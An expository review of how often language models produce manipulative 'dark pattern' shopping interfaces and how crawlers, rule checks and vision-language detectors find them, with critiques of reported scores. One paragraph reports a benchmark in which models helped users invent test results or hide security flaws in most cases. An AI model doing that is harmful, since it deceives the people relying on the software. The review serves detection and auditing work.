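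The prompts also worked better against some strategies than others. With the human-values prompt, instances of interface interference fell from 43 to 26 and forced action from 15 to 6, but social engineering stayed at 11. This is worrying because social engineering includes false urgency and guilt-inducing wording, which are easier to call manipulative than a bright button.

The coders read the design rationales, so part of the measured reduction might come from rationales that described the same buttons more innocently. Some changes were clearly in the interfaces themselves, such as calmer colours and a "View Details" button in place of "Buy Now".

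Even with the most effective instruction, more than a third of the components contained a manipulative pattern. The six-rule prompt was close to the coders' checklist, but 46% of the resulting components still failed that checklist. A developer who adds such an instruction would still need to check the result.

### Comparison with sites designed by people

Chen and colleagues also compared their components with the human-designed shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They concluded that language models are more likely than human designers to produce interface interference and less likely to use social engineering. Most of the difference could come from how the researchers collected the data.

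The 2019 crawl searched the text of web pages, so it could detect a message such as "Only 3 left" but not an oversized green button beside a faint grey link. If a group of shops had 100 urgency messages and 300 buttons that steered people by colour and size, a text search would find only the messages and put social engineering at 100%. Chen's coders, by contrast, looked at pictures of every component and had an explicit rule about colour.

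The comparison also uses each strategy's share of the patterns found, so it doesn't measure how often either group uses a strategy. If a model added a coloured button to every component and kept all its urgency messages, the share of social engineering would fall even though shoppers would see just as much of it.

The mix of patterns also depends on the scope of the request. Chen and colleagues found no testimonials, probably because a shopping cart or sign-up form, unlike a whole page, has no natural place for one. They cite Krauß's study as further evidence that interface interference is the models' most common strategy, but in the draft of that paper, Krauß and colleagues recorded more instances of social engineering (55) than of interface interference (36). Discounts, one of the debatable additions, account for 18 of the 55, but social engineering still leads without them. When ChatGPT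 wrote whole shop pages, its mix of patterns was closer to that of the human-designed sites. This weakens the argument that the models' patterns are too different from those in human designs to be simple copies.

We also can't compare the overall rates, because the crawl's figure of one shopping site in nine is a minimum and covers only patterns detectable in text. The human-made sites also had access to outside software that an isolated component lacks. The crawl's researchers found companies selling plug-ins for shops, including some that advertised the ability to display fake orders.

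A fair comparison would require the same coders to label a mix of carts, banners and sign-up forms from real and generated shops, without seeing design rationales or knowing where each item came from. Neither team did this, so it remains unknown whether generated shops are more or less manipulative than those designed by people.

### Newer models and app builders

The published rates leave out much of what a current tool can build, partly because the components in *Deception at Scale* had no JavaScript. In Krauß's study, where models could use it, some pages had countdown timers, and ChatGPT also proposed pop-ups that appear when the user moves the mouse to close the tab. *Deception at Scale* probably underestimates the rate of these patterns, even if its treatment of colour makes its overall figure too high. Both studies also cover only online shops, so there is no comparable rate for games,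 banking apps or social media.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published audit of manipulative design in interfaces generated by 2026 models or by app builders such as Lovable and v0, which turn a plain-language description into a working site or app. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) tests a detector on 2,100 web pages but gives no rate for generated interfaces.

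In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, software tasks in which the user openly wanted to mislead someone, for example by inventing test results or hiding a security flaw. Without any added reward or pressure, the models gave substantive help in 64% of cases, including cases where they helped but also gave a warning. The tasks did not test interfaces for manipulative design, and complying with an explicit request is different from adding a preselected option that nobody asked for. But the result gives little reason to assume that newer models would refuse to build a manipulative page.

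Researchers have examined app builders for faults other than manipulative design. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) compares code from Lovable, v0 and Replit ("vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model). *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) examines how alike the resulting sites look. *Design Theater* checked whether tools including v0 and Bolt had built the features they promised.

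*Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Lin, proposes an audit of such tools for manipulative design. Lin would generate 600 designs using coding agents such as Cursor, visual generators such as v0, and site builders such as Framer AI. Each kind of tool would receive four kinds of prompt: neutral, business-oriented, creative, and openly manipulative, such as a request to make cancelling as difficult as possible. The paper contains no data, and no results appear to have been published since.

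Lin's plan would fill several of the gaps because it covers multi-step flows and tools that people use to publish real sites. But it could understate the rate of manipulative designs, because people would review only the designs that software had flagged for signs such as low-contrast text, unequal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, or phrases like "offer expires". A cart with no remove button might trigger none of these checks, and the audit would count it as clean. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the unflagged designs to estimate how many patterns the software had missed.

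Lin would also score severity, with 1 point for guilt-laden wording or mild social engineering, 3 for obstruction or hidden terms, and 5 for direct financial harm or serious privacy violations. This would distinguish a hidden charge from a bright button, whereas a simple count of components with "at least one pattern" treats them as equal. The weights are a judgment, however, and under them a tool that produced five guilt-laden buttons would score the same as one that secretly turned a free trial into a paid subscription.

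Researchers could also study existing applications rather than generate new designs in a laboratory. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected 9,041 vibe-coded applications for a security study, including 8,695 web applications. Coders could label a random sample of those for manipulative design. The sample would show what people actually asked for and kept, so it would also reflect any manipulative patterns that developers had removed or added by hand.

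## What do crawlers and rule-based checks find?

A crawler is a program that opens web pages and follows links automatically, and a rule-based check flags any page that meets a written condition. Together they can cover far more pages than people labeling them by hand, and anyone can look up which rule flagged a page. They work best on patterns that leave a fixed trace, such as a stock phrase, an extra click or a countdown timer that restarts, and less well on patterns that depend on how the page looks or whether its claims are true.

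### How the 2019 shopping crawl worked

*Dark Patterns at Scale* used software to collect and sort text from online shops, but people decided what was manipulative. The researchers started with 361,102 popular websites, used a commercial classifier to pick out the shops, and kept the 19,455 in English. A crawler then searched each shop for product pages, which it recognised by their "Add to cart" buttons, and found 53,180 on 11,286 sites.

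Another crawler imitated a shopper by choosing a size or colour, adding the product to the cart and going to the checkout, without buying anything. In a test, it reached the checkout from 66 of 100 product pages. Some of the failures involved products with complicated options, such as a rug that needed dimensions.

The crawler split the pages into about 13 million segments, small visible blocks of text such as a button label or a line about delivery. The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became identical, and then removed duplicates. That left about 1.3 million segments, which a clustering program sorted into 10,277 groups with similar wording.

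One researcher scanned the groups and kept 1,768 that might contain manipulative designs. Two researchers examined 200 of these, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.74, and one person examined the rest. The researchers also checked screenshots and visited the sites. The method didn't require a list of suspicious phrases in advance, so it could find wording the researchers hadn't thought of.

They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites. Nearly three quarters were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) or notices about other shoppers' activity (313).

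The researchers had the crawler return every four hours for five days to check which timers were false. Of the 393 timers, 157 either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer continued. The researchers also read the page source behind the activity notices and found 29 that were false or misleading. Most of the sites with these notices generated them at random, for example by using a random number for how many people were "currently viewing" a product. The researchers skipped notices that came from a shop's server because they couldn't inspect the code that produced them.

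Consumer regulators use similar tests. The Dutch authority ACM automatically checked thousands of online stores and told dozens to stop using misleading timers. Ireland's CCPC advises shoppers in *Dark patterns* (2023) to reload the page and see whether the timer resets.

### What the text did not reveal

The crawl found only 25 cases of visual interference, where colour or size steers people towards a choice. The crawler had saved the colours and dimensions of every segment, but the clustering used only the words. Reviewers noticed those 25 cases while looking at text.

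This method would probably find the guilt-inducing decline button in the cancellation dialog from earlier. It could miss the preselected option, because the text "Pause my membership instead" is the same whether or not the option is selected.

Missing elements are even harder to detect, because a close button that doesn't exist produces no segment to review. This matters for generated interfaces, since Chen and colleagues counted 114 instances of hidden or missing information in their components.

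The crawler also skipped home pages, search results and account creation, and it couldn't observe anything after a purchase. It found only five cases of hidden costs, but these tend to appear at the end of checkout, which the crawler often failed to reach. The low count is therefore weak evidence that hidden costs are rare.

### UMBRA's rules for cookie banners

Cookie banners ask visitors whether a site may store small files that can track them. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) describes UMBRA, a tool that checks these banners against 19 rules. Ten of the rules come from an earlier tool presented in *DarkDialogs* (Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods, 2023).

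UMBRA first looks for the cookie banner, using known code labels, keywords and the banner's position on top of the page. It then sorts the controls by their wording into types such as accept, reject, settings and close. Finally, it records the site's cookies in four situations: before any choice, after accepting, after rejecting and after closing the banner.

The rules are simple conditions on this information. One flags a banner that covers more than 60% of the window. Another flags a banner if rejecting takes more clicks than accepting. A rule for "pay to opt out" checks for a price word such as "subscribe" near a consent word such as "reject".

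Singh and colleagues tested seven of their nine new rules against human labels on about 500 sites. The last column below shows how many of the 838 banners in their European crawl each rule flagged.

| The rule flags a banner if... | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | EU banners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it doesn't explain what cookies are | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | over 99% |
| it doesn't state their purpose | 96.8% | 86.1% | 97.8% | 51% |
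| rejecting costs money | 99.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 9% |
| visitors can't withdraw consent later | 97.8% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 43% |
| withdrawing consent is hard | 96.8% | 97.2% | 96.4% | 33% |
| it gives no clear legal basis | 92.4% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 20% |
| rejecting takes more clicks than accepting | 97.4% | 95.1% | 97.8% | 62% |

UMBRA also found that 45% of the European sites with banners set cookies before users made any choice, and that cookies persisted after a rejection on 23%. The paper's EU figure for difficult withdrawal, 57%, excludes sites where withdrawal was impossible. The American and global figures include those sites, so the comparable EU figure is 33%.

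### How far to trust UMBRA's results

The advertised accuracy of 99% applies only to the best rules. The top-scoring rule checks whether a site explains what cookies are. About 490 of the 500 test sites didn't, so a program that flagged every banner would have scored about 98%. It is also doubtful whether this omission is manipulative, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the law doesn't explicitly require a definition in every case.

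The rule for paid opt-outs is a better test because the pattern is rare. Its scores correspond to finding 24 of 26 cases with three false alarms, which is a good result, though on a small number of cases.

One researcher produced the human labels for all 500 sites from snapshots that UMBRA had taken. Another checked 50 of the sites, and the paper reports no kappa. If UMBRA captured the wrong part of a page, the labeller saw the same wrong part, so the scores may leave out many failures that happen before any rule runs.

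Five of the ten older rules flagged nothing in any region, including the rules for a highlighted accept button and for a reject option hidden behind a settings page. Singh and colleagues suggest that fines led many sites to stop using banners with only an accept button. But UMBRA also found that rejecting took more clicks than accepting on about 60% of banners, and nearly all of those should have triggered one of the older rules. The paper also links some banner suppliers to highlighted accept buttons, even though the rule for those buttons flagged nothing. Most likely, some of the rules, or the code that reported their results, didn't work.

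Another large crawl makes the zeros look even less plausible. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) compared each banner's accept button with its button for rejecting, saving or closing. Its rule flags a pair if their main colours differ by more than about 64 in red, green or blue, on a scale of 0 to 255, or if the non-accept button has smaller or lighter text. The rule flagged 68% of the 16,122 banners that had both buttons on the first screen.

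On 500 sites that the researchers checked by hand, this rule found 60 of 83 cases and raised no false alarms. It missed most of the others because the software hadn't found the banner or the button. The researchers report that an earlier keyword search found only a third of the reject buttons that their trained text classifier found. UMBRA relies heavily on keywords, so it may have the same problem.

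The two crawls also produced different estimates of how often sites ignore a rejection. Bouhoula and colleagues reported 65% of sites with a reject button, while UMBRA's figure was roughly a quarter of all banners. The different denominators explain part of the gap, and the teams also counted cookies differently. Bouhoula's team used a classifier to identify advertising and analytics cookies and required at least two to flag a site. UMBRA's rule, as written, would flag a site for any remaining cookie, even one that only records the visitor's refusal.

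### Why cookie banners suit rules

Cookie banners all serve the same purpose and have only a few kinds of control. Many sites also buy them from a handful of suppliers, so the wording and layout repeat. This makes it practical to list the common phrases and test the list.

European law also provides a standard: rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting them. A program can count the clicks each choice takes, then inspect the cookies to check whether a rejection worked. Shopping pages have no agreed standard for how prominent a "Buy now" button may be, and no file that records whether a customer was misled.

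In a doctoral thesis, Kocyigit proposes measurable features for cookie consent but finds that rule-based tools struggle with manipulative designs in general, because these designs vary and keep changing. Bouhoula and colleagues say that even for cookie banners, someone must confirm a violation by hand before a regulator acts on it.

### DarkPatternDetector

Pandey tried to apply rules to websites in general, including shops, games and educational sites. The resulting tool, DarkPatternDetector, combines three kinds of check.

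The interface checks look for an element whose size and colour contrast put it more than two standard deviations above the page's average, a task that takes more than three extra clicks, or a close button that is off the screen or less than 30% opaque. Pandey used 500 harmless pages to set these thresholds so that the tool would flag fewer than 5% of them.

The language check uses a small language model trained on 12,000 labelled phrases. It flags a text if the model rates it at least 75% likely to be deceptive and it also has either a strongly negative tone or at least two time-pressure words per 20 words. The second condition probably prevents some false alarms, but it could cause the check to miss a cheerful guilt trip such as "No thanks, I love paying full price".

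The timing checks look for buttons that move, prompts that repeat more often as the user hesitates, and delays of more than half a second that coincide with an offer to upgrade. These signals raise a page's severity score.

On 2,100 pages, half of which contained manipulative designs, the tool had a precision of 91% and a recall of 88%. Two experts had verified the manipulative pages, with a kappa of 0.87. These figures are good, but Pandey gives no results for individual patterns, doesn't explain how the pages were chosen, and doesn't link to the data or code. The paper's title refers to AI-generated interfaces, but nothing in the paper shows that the test pages were AI-generated.

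The even split between manipulative and non-manipulative pages also inflates the precision, which would fall to about 56% if only one page in nine were manipulative. Pandey reports that the false alarms included ordinary cookie banners and pop-ups, and that the tool could mistake a slow network for a deliberate delay.

The size-and-contrast rule also has a problem with small generated components, because in a set of five or fewer values, none can be more than two standard deviations above the average. A dialog with a title, a sentence and two buttons could therefore never trigger the rule, however large the accept button was.

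### Checking generated code before anyone visits the page

An auditor can run rules on a generated page as soon as the model has written it. Some checks need only the HTML. For example, the attribute "checked" marks a box as ticked in advance. Other checks need a browser to render the page first, so that a program can measure buttons or test timers.

The table gives a simple rule for each of four patterns. The thresholds for buttons are illustrative.

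| Pattern | What the rule flags | Harmless case it flags | Manipulative case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected option | Any box that is ticked when the page loads | "Use my delivery address for billing" | A script that adds insurance to the cart without showing a box |
| Unequal buttons | An accept button with twice the area or contrast of the decline button | A bright "Save" beside a plain "Cancel" in a settings form | Two equal buttons, one with guilt-laden wording |
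| Restarting timer | A deadline that moves when the page reloads | A warning before automatic sign-out | A timer that ends on time although the offer continues |
| No way to close a dialog | An overlay with no close, cancel or decline button | A "processing payment" message that disappears by itself | A close button that opens another offer |

The timer rule could work like this:

```
check_restarting_timer(page):
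    set the browser's clock to 12:00 and open the page
    for each countdown:
        old_deadline = 12:00 + time remaining

    set the clock to 12:05
    reload the page, keeping cookies and stored data
    for each countdown:
        new_deadline = 12:05 + time remaining
        if new_deadline is over 10 seconds later than old_deadline:
            flag this countdown
```

In the cancellation dialog, the clock shows ten minutes at both 12:00 and 12:05, so the deadline moves from 12:10 to 12:15 and the rule flags it. If the offer really ended at 12:10, the clock would show five minutes on the second visit and the dialog would pass. The browser has to keep its stored data between visits because an honest site may save each visitor's deadline there.

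A rule that flags any countdown that restarts when the page is reloaded would wrongly flag a banking page that says "You will be signed out in 10 minutes". Reloading the page counts as activity, so the bank has a good reason to restart the clock. An auditor could limit the rule to countdowns near words such as "offer" or "sale", but it would then miss a false "Your cart will expire in 10 minutes". Telling these countdowns apart requires some understanding of the text, which is one reason to combine rules with a language model.

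### Source code and repeated samples

An auditor who has the source code avoids several problems that crawlers face. The auditor does not have to search for the checkout if the model has just written it. The auditor can also read the script behind a message and, if the project includes the server's code, check the kinds of notices that the 2019 researchers had to skip. This makes it easy to find a random number presented as a count of current shoppers.

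The truth of a claim can't always be checked from the page's code. A rule can flag "Only 3 left" in a newly generated page, but judging whether the message is true requires knowing whether the developer will connect it to the real stock.

The auditor can also request the same page from a model many times. A crawl counts patterns on existing sites, while repeated samples estimate how often a model produces a pattern in response to a particular prompt. Chen and colleagues used six samples per condition. If a pattern appears in 10% of a model's attempts, there is a 53% chance that six samples will contain no example of it. An auditor would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

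Sampling more pages reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a rule's errors. Suppose a rule finds 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of clean pages. If 10% of a model's pages contain the pattern, the rule will flag 7% of all pages correctly and 4.5% wrongly, for a total of 11.5%. With 10,000 pages, the auditor would get a precise estimate of 11.5%, although the true rate is 10%. To correct the estimate, people would have to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged pages.

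Comparisons between prompts are more robust. If a business-oriented prompt raises the true rate from 10% to 30%, the rate measured by the same rule would rise from 11.5% to 24.5%. The measured change is too small but in the right direction, as long as the rule's error rates are the same for both prompts. They may differ if, for example, one prompt makes every button brighter and this increases the false alarms from a colour rule.

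Repeated samples could also help auditors find patterns that nobody has written a rule for. An auditor might generate 1,000 sign-up forms, group their text as the 2019 researchers did, and have people review the groups. Missing elements would also be easier to notice, because if 950 of the forms had a close button, the other 50 would stand out. But this comparison fails when the model usually leaves the element out. In Chen and colleagues' sample, over 66% of the membership sign-up forms had no privacy policy, so the forms that included one would have looked like the exceptions.

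## How well do vision and language models judge a single screen?

Detectors that work from a screenshot examine what the user sees, so they don't have to reconstruct a page's appearance from its code. Since 2023, researchers have reported F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.93 for these systems, but much of that variation comes from differences between the tests. The best systems are good at recognising manipulative wording and can often detect preselected options and buttons that make one choice more prominent than another. They can't tell whether a claim on the screen is true or what will happen on the next screen.

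### Combining cues: AidUI and UIGuard

*AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) is a detector built on the idea that several weak cues can add up to good evidence. A large button or the phrase "I agree to" proves little on its own, but the two together next to a small, dim alternative are more suspicious.

AidUI extracts the text from a screenshot and compares it with a list of phrases, such as "only [number] in stock". For each match, it checks up to four cues worth one point each: the phrase itself, a related phrase nearby, strong brightness contrast with a neighbouring element, and a clear difference in size. The score is the share of points earned. Separately, a vision model looks for six kinds of icon, such as a switch that is turned on, and its confidence makes up 20% of the final score where an icon is relevant.

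Suppose the cancellation dialog presented its preselected option as a switch labelled "I agree to pause my membership". The label matches a listed phrase, contrasts with its neighbour and differs from it in size, but no related phrase is nearby. It therefore scores three of four points, or 0.75. If the vision model detects the switch with 90% confidence, the final score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78.

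The dialog's actual wording is "Pause my membership instead", which matches none of the sample phrases in the paper. AidUI compares brightness and size only for text that has already matched, so it would probably miss the option. It would also miss the guilt-laden button, because guilt is not among its ten patterns.

Mansur and colleagues tested AidUI on 501 screenshots of apps and websites, of which 258 contained manipulative designs. AidUI had a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.65. It did best on patterns with stock phrases, such as limited-time messages (F1 of 0.83), and worst on disguised advertisements (0.41). It wrongly flagged 36 of the 243 clean screens, mostly for preselected options.

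The researchers then removed cues to find out which ones mattered. With text alone, recall was 0.44. Adding size comparisons raised it to 0.65, and adding brightness as well raised it only to 0.67. Colour may still matter, because AidUI only sorts elements into mostly dark, mostly bright and neither, so a vivid green button and a grey one of similar brightness would fall into the same category.

*Unveiling the Tricks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presented UIGuard, a detector for mobile apps. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of *Deception at Scale*.) UIGuard extracts six properties from a screenshot: the type and position of each element, its text, the meaning of its icons, whether it is switched on, its colours, and its relationship to other elements. It then checks them against a knowledge base, a set of written rules about how each pattern usually looks.

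Two of the researchers labelled 6,352 screens from Android apps and found 14 types of pattern on 1,353 of them. UIGuard had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.79. It was 93% accurate at detecting whether a screen contained any pattern, although a detector that never flagged a screen would have been 79% accurate.

UIGuard and AidUI can both show the cue that triggered a warning, so their mistakes are easy to investigate. But someone has to anticipate the wording and layout of every pattern, and a code-generating model can phrase the same guilt trip in many ways.

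### What an object detector can recognise

Object detection models draw boxes around the things in a picture and name each one. YOLO ("you only look once") is a family of fast object detection models. In *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained one of them, YOLOv12x, on 4,066 screenshots from 194 online platforms. The platforms, most of them popular in South Korea, included shops, travel sites, banks, government services and newspapers.

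The detector scored 92.8% on mAP@50. Under this measure, a predicted box is correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the box a person drew is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Average precision summarises how precise the detector stays as it is made to find more of the objects, and mAP is the mean of this value across all object classes. It processed 40.5 images per second, fast enough to check pages while somebody browses.

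The detector's five classes are buttons, checkboxes, input fields, pop-ups and QR codes. These are ordinary parts of an interface, and the labels don't record which of them are manipulative. Given the cancellation dialog, the detector would draw boxes around the pop-up and its buttons, and it would do the same for an honest dialog with the same layout. The 92.8% therefore doesn't measure how well it detects manipulation, although the paper presents it that way. It also isn't the share of elements the detector found, which was 78% for buttons and 73% for input fields.

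The model has only one class for checkboxes, so its output doesn't distinguish a ticked box from an empty one. It also doesn't read text, and would struggle to, because the researchers set the training image size to 640 pixels. The screenshots in *Don't Click That* average 2,156 pixels wide to keep small text legible, since that text is often the only sign of a pattern. Shrinking one of them to 640 pixels would reduce a 14-pixel letter to about 4 pixels.

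Researchers could instead train an object detector on bounding boxes labelled "manipulative" and "harmless". Size would probably be a useful cue, since the deceptive elements in *Don't Click That* cover more than twice the area of the correct ones on average. But a detector that relied on size would miss a small pre-ticked checkbox. Object detection is more useful as a first step, to locate the elements that another model will judge.

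### AutoBot: from screenshot to table

Nayak, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*, used this division of labour for AutoBot. It works in four steps:

1. Text-recognition software extracts the words on the page and their positions. AutoBot also estimates the font size, text colour and background colour.
2. Three small YOLO models find buttons, checkboxes, radio buttons and switches, and determine whether each of the last three is on or off.
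3. AutoBot matches each control with its text to produce a table that the researchers call an ElementMap.
4. A language model reads the table and gives each row a category, a specific pattern and a reason.

For the cancellation dialog, part of the table might look like this, with invented measurements:

| Element | Text | Font size | Text colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio button, selected | Pause my membership instead | 18 | Black | White |
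| Button | No thanks, I don't care about saving money | 11 | Grey | White |
| Text | Offer ends in 09:58 | 16 | Red | White |

The language model could label these rows as preselection, confirmshaming and fake urgency. Unlike AidUI, it can recognise a guilt trip without matching the wording to a listed phrase.

Nayak and colleagues chose a table because multimodal language models made mistakes when they judged screenshots directly. In the paper's examples, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both misjudged how prominent the buttons in a cookie banner were. The table replaces the model's visual impression with measured colours and sizes. These are only two examples, and newer models may not make the same mistakes.

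The researchers trained the YOLO models on about 62,000 screenshots, which they made by having v0 generate 7,500 websites and rendering them in different styles. Each site's code provided the position and state of every control, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand. On screenshots of real shopping sites, the three models together reached an F1 of 0.91 for finding the controls.

The main language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, initially flagged too many harmless elements, so the researchers added a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking, to recheck every page with a flagged element. This greatly reduced false alarms.

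The researchers also wanted a version that could run on a user's own computer, so that screenshots of private pages would not have to leave it. They ran the Gemini version on 11,118 websites and used its labels and reasons to train two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Flan-T5. Training a small model on a large one's outputs in this way is called distillation. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Flan-T5 has about half as many. The small models can reproduce Gemini's mistakes because no person corrected the labels.

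### AutoBot's results by pattern

The main test used screenshots from 1,152 websites. About half were shops where the 2019 crawl had found manipulative designs, and the rest were popular sites of all kinds. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 screenshots, with a kappa of 0.89, and then divided up the others. They marked 1,779 elements as deceptive and 22,618 as harmless.

With Gemini, AutoBot had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97 for deceptive elements, which gives the F1 of 0.93 in the paper's abstract. This score counts an element as correct if AutoBot recognised it as deceptive, even if it named the wrong pattern. The other rows in this table require the right pattern.

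| Pattern | Elements | F1, Gemini | F1, Qwen | F1, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmshaming | 42 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Forced action | 414 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Fake scarcity or urgency | 211 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hidden subscription | 379 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Visual interference, such as tiny print | 48 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Disguised ads | 306 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Nudge, such as a faint "Reject" button | 143 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
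| Trick wording | 190 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hidden costs | 28 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Preselection | 18 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Any deceptive element | 1,779 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The Gemini version's precision and recall imply about 190 false alarms, or one for every six pages. T5 would raise about 660, more than one for every two pages. T5 has an overall F1 of 0.82, but it almost never identifies some visual patterns correctly. A browser extension based on T5 could warn people that something may be wrong but often couldn't identify the problem.

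Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. Gemini confused nudges with forced action in cookie notices, and it misclassified promotional text inside product pictures as disguised advertising. AutoBot flagged harmless text on Wikipedia as trick wording because the text mentioned money.

AutoBot's 0.95 for fake scarcity and urgency measures how well it recognises scarcity and urgency messages, whether or not they are fake, because the researchers labelled screenshots, which can't show whether such a message is true. Judging by the data from the 2019 crawl, a detector that called every countdown timer in it fake would have been right about only 40% of them.

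### DPGuard: a filter and an evolving prompt

In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave screenshots directly to a multimodal model. They revised UIGuard's list of patterns to cover more privacy and security risks, resulting in 21 categories. For example, they restored "forced enrollment", which applies when a screen requires registration, with no way to skip it.

They also collected 6,725 screenshots of apps and websites. The paper reports 10,421 instances of deceptive patterns, but 3,377 of these are clean images counted as instances of "no deceptive pattern", which leaves 7,044 real ones.

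The detector DPGuard has two stages. An image classifier first decides whether a screen contains any manipulative pattern, which avoids sending every screen to a large model. If the classifier flags a screen, GPT-4o names the patterns. The classifier had a recall of 0.88, so about one manipulative screen in eight never reached GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's instructions came from an automated search. The researchers wrote a simple prompt, and GPT-4o produced variations by rephrasing it, adding checks (such as looking at colours) or deleting misleading instructions. The researchers discarded variations that differed too much from the original, tried the others on 100 screenshots and kept the best as the basis for the next round. After 25 rounds, the F1 averaged over categories had risen from 0.35 to 0.41. Such a modest gain from so much searching suggests that the wording of the prompt was not the main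 obstacle.

The full system's results depend heavily on how they are averaged. A micro average pools all the decisions, so common categories dominate it, while a macro average gives every category equal weight. For mobile apps, DPGuard's F1 was 0.73 micro-averaged and 0.44 macro-averaged. The 3,018 clean screens, on which DPGuard scored 0.98, raise the micro average. The test seems to include every clean screen in the collection, so the classifier may have been trained on some of them.

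For websites, the averages were lower, at 0.50 and 0.35. DPGuard did well on disguised ads (0.81) but poorly on preselection (0.28) and hidden costs (0.25).

Shi and colleagues also report that GPT-4o alone was much worse than the classifier at deciding whether a screen contained any pattern, with a precision of 0.38 compared with 0.86. Most of this gap seems to arise because fewer of the screens in GPT-4o's test contained a pattern. The published precision and recall figures imply about 16%, compared with 48% in the classifier's test. At 48%, GPT-4o's precision would have been about 0.75, still below the classifier's 0.86.

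### DeceptiLens: reference material and explanations

*DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o written definitions using retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The collection contains two papers, the one that introduced the Gray ontology and *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* Each prompt asks whether a screen contains one named pattern, such as Bad Defaults. GPT-4o then lists the measurable features on the screen, assesses them step by step and gives a conclusion with a reference.

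Fourteen researchers who had published on manipulative design answered the same questions, with three researchers assigned to each screenshot. The questions covered 13 patterns, which Kocyigit and colleagues had merged into nine groups. All three experts agreed on 72% of the screenshots, and their agreement was 0.57 on a version of kappa for more than two people.

The paper gives an overall accuracy of 90.54%, but this can't be right. It reports 88.67% for the screens with unanimous experts and 57.14% for the others, and a combined figure can't be higher than both of its parts. The percentages fit a test of 74 screenshots:

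| Experts' verdict | Screenshots | DeceptiLens agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous: pattern present | 38 | 38 |
| Unanimous: pattern absent | 15 | 9 |
| Two to one: pattern present | 13 | 11 |
| Two to one: pattern absent | 8 | 1 |
| All | 74 | 59 (80%) |

DeceptiLens found every pattern the experts agreed on, as the paper emphasises, but it also flagged 13 of the 23 screens that most experts considered clean. On the contested screens, its agreement with the majority was no better than chance, with a kappa of about −0.03.

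The F1 of 0.87 is correct, but a program that always answered yes would have scored 0.82, because the experts found the named pattern on 51 of the 74 screens. These figures support the conclusion that DeceptiLens rarely misses a pattern it has been told to look for but often reports one where experts don't. That is narrower than Kocyigit and colleagues' conclusion that it is about as accurate as human experts.

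The experts rated the explanations highly, with medians on a five-point scale of 5 for clarity and correctness and 4 for completeness and verifiability. In comments and interviews, however, they described some serious faults. One explanation relied on a box being ticked when it was not, and others assumed that a claim was false. One expert objected to the phrase "may make users feel" because it was so cautious that it might always be true.

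A good explanation helps reviewers only if they check it against the screen. Several experts admitted they trusted an explanation partly because it cited a paper they knew. Kocyigit and colleagues worry that users will do the same, and suggest asking people for their own verdict before showing them the system's.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

| System | Input | Patterns covered | Test set | Reported score |
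|---|---|---|---|---|
| AidUI | Screenshot | 10 | 501 app and web screens | F1 0.65 |
| UIGuard | Screenshot | 14 | 6,352 app screens | F1 0.79 |
| YOLOv12x detector | Screenshot | None (5 kinds of interface element) | Part of 4,066 app and web screens | mAP@50 92.8% |
| AutoBot with Gemini | Screenshot, converted to a table | 11, of which 10 appeared in the test | 24,397 elements on 1,152 websites | F1 0.93, deceptive or not |
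| DPGuard | Screenshot | 21 | Most of 6,725 app and web screens | F1 0.66 micro, 0.44 macro |
| DeceptiLens | Screenshot and the name of a pattern | 13, in 9 groups | 74 app and web screens | F1 0.87 |

These scores measure performance on different tasks. AutoBot had to judge every element on a page, DPGuard had to choose from 21 categories, and DeceptiLens had to answer yes or no about an already named pattern. The last task is much easier because the system is told what to look for.

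The proportion of positive cases also varies widely between tests. About 7% of the elements in AutoBot's test were deceptive, while 69% of the screens in DeceptiLens's test contained the named pattern. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.14 on the first test and 0.82 on the second.

Running several detectors on the same screens removes only some of these differences. Shi and colleagues ran UIGuard on their mobile screenshots and reported a macro F1 of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for DPGuard, but they gave UIGuard a zero for every category it was not designed to detect. Averaged over only clean screens and the 12 patterns UIGuard supports, the scores are 0.48 for UIGuard and 0.54 for DPGuard.

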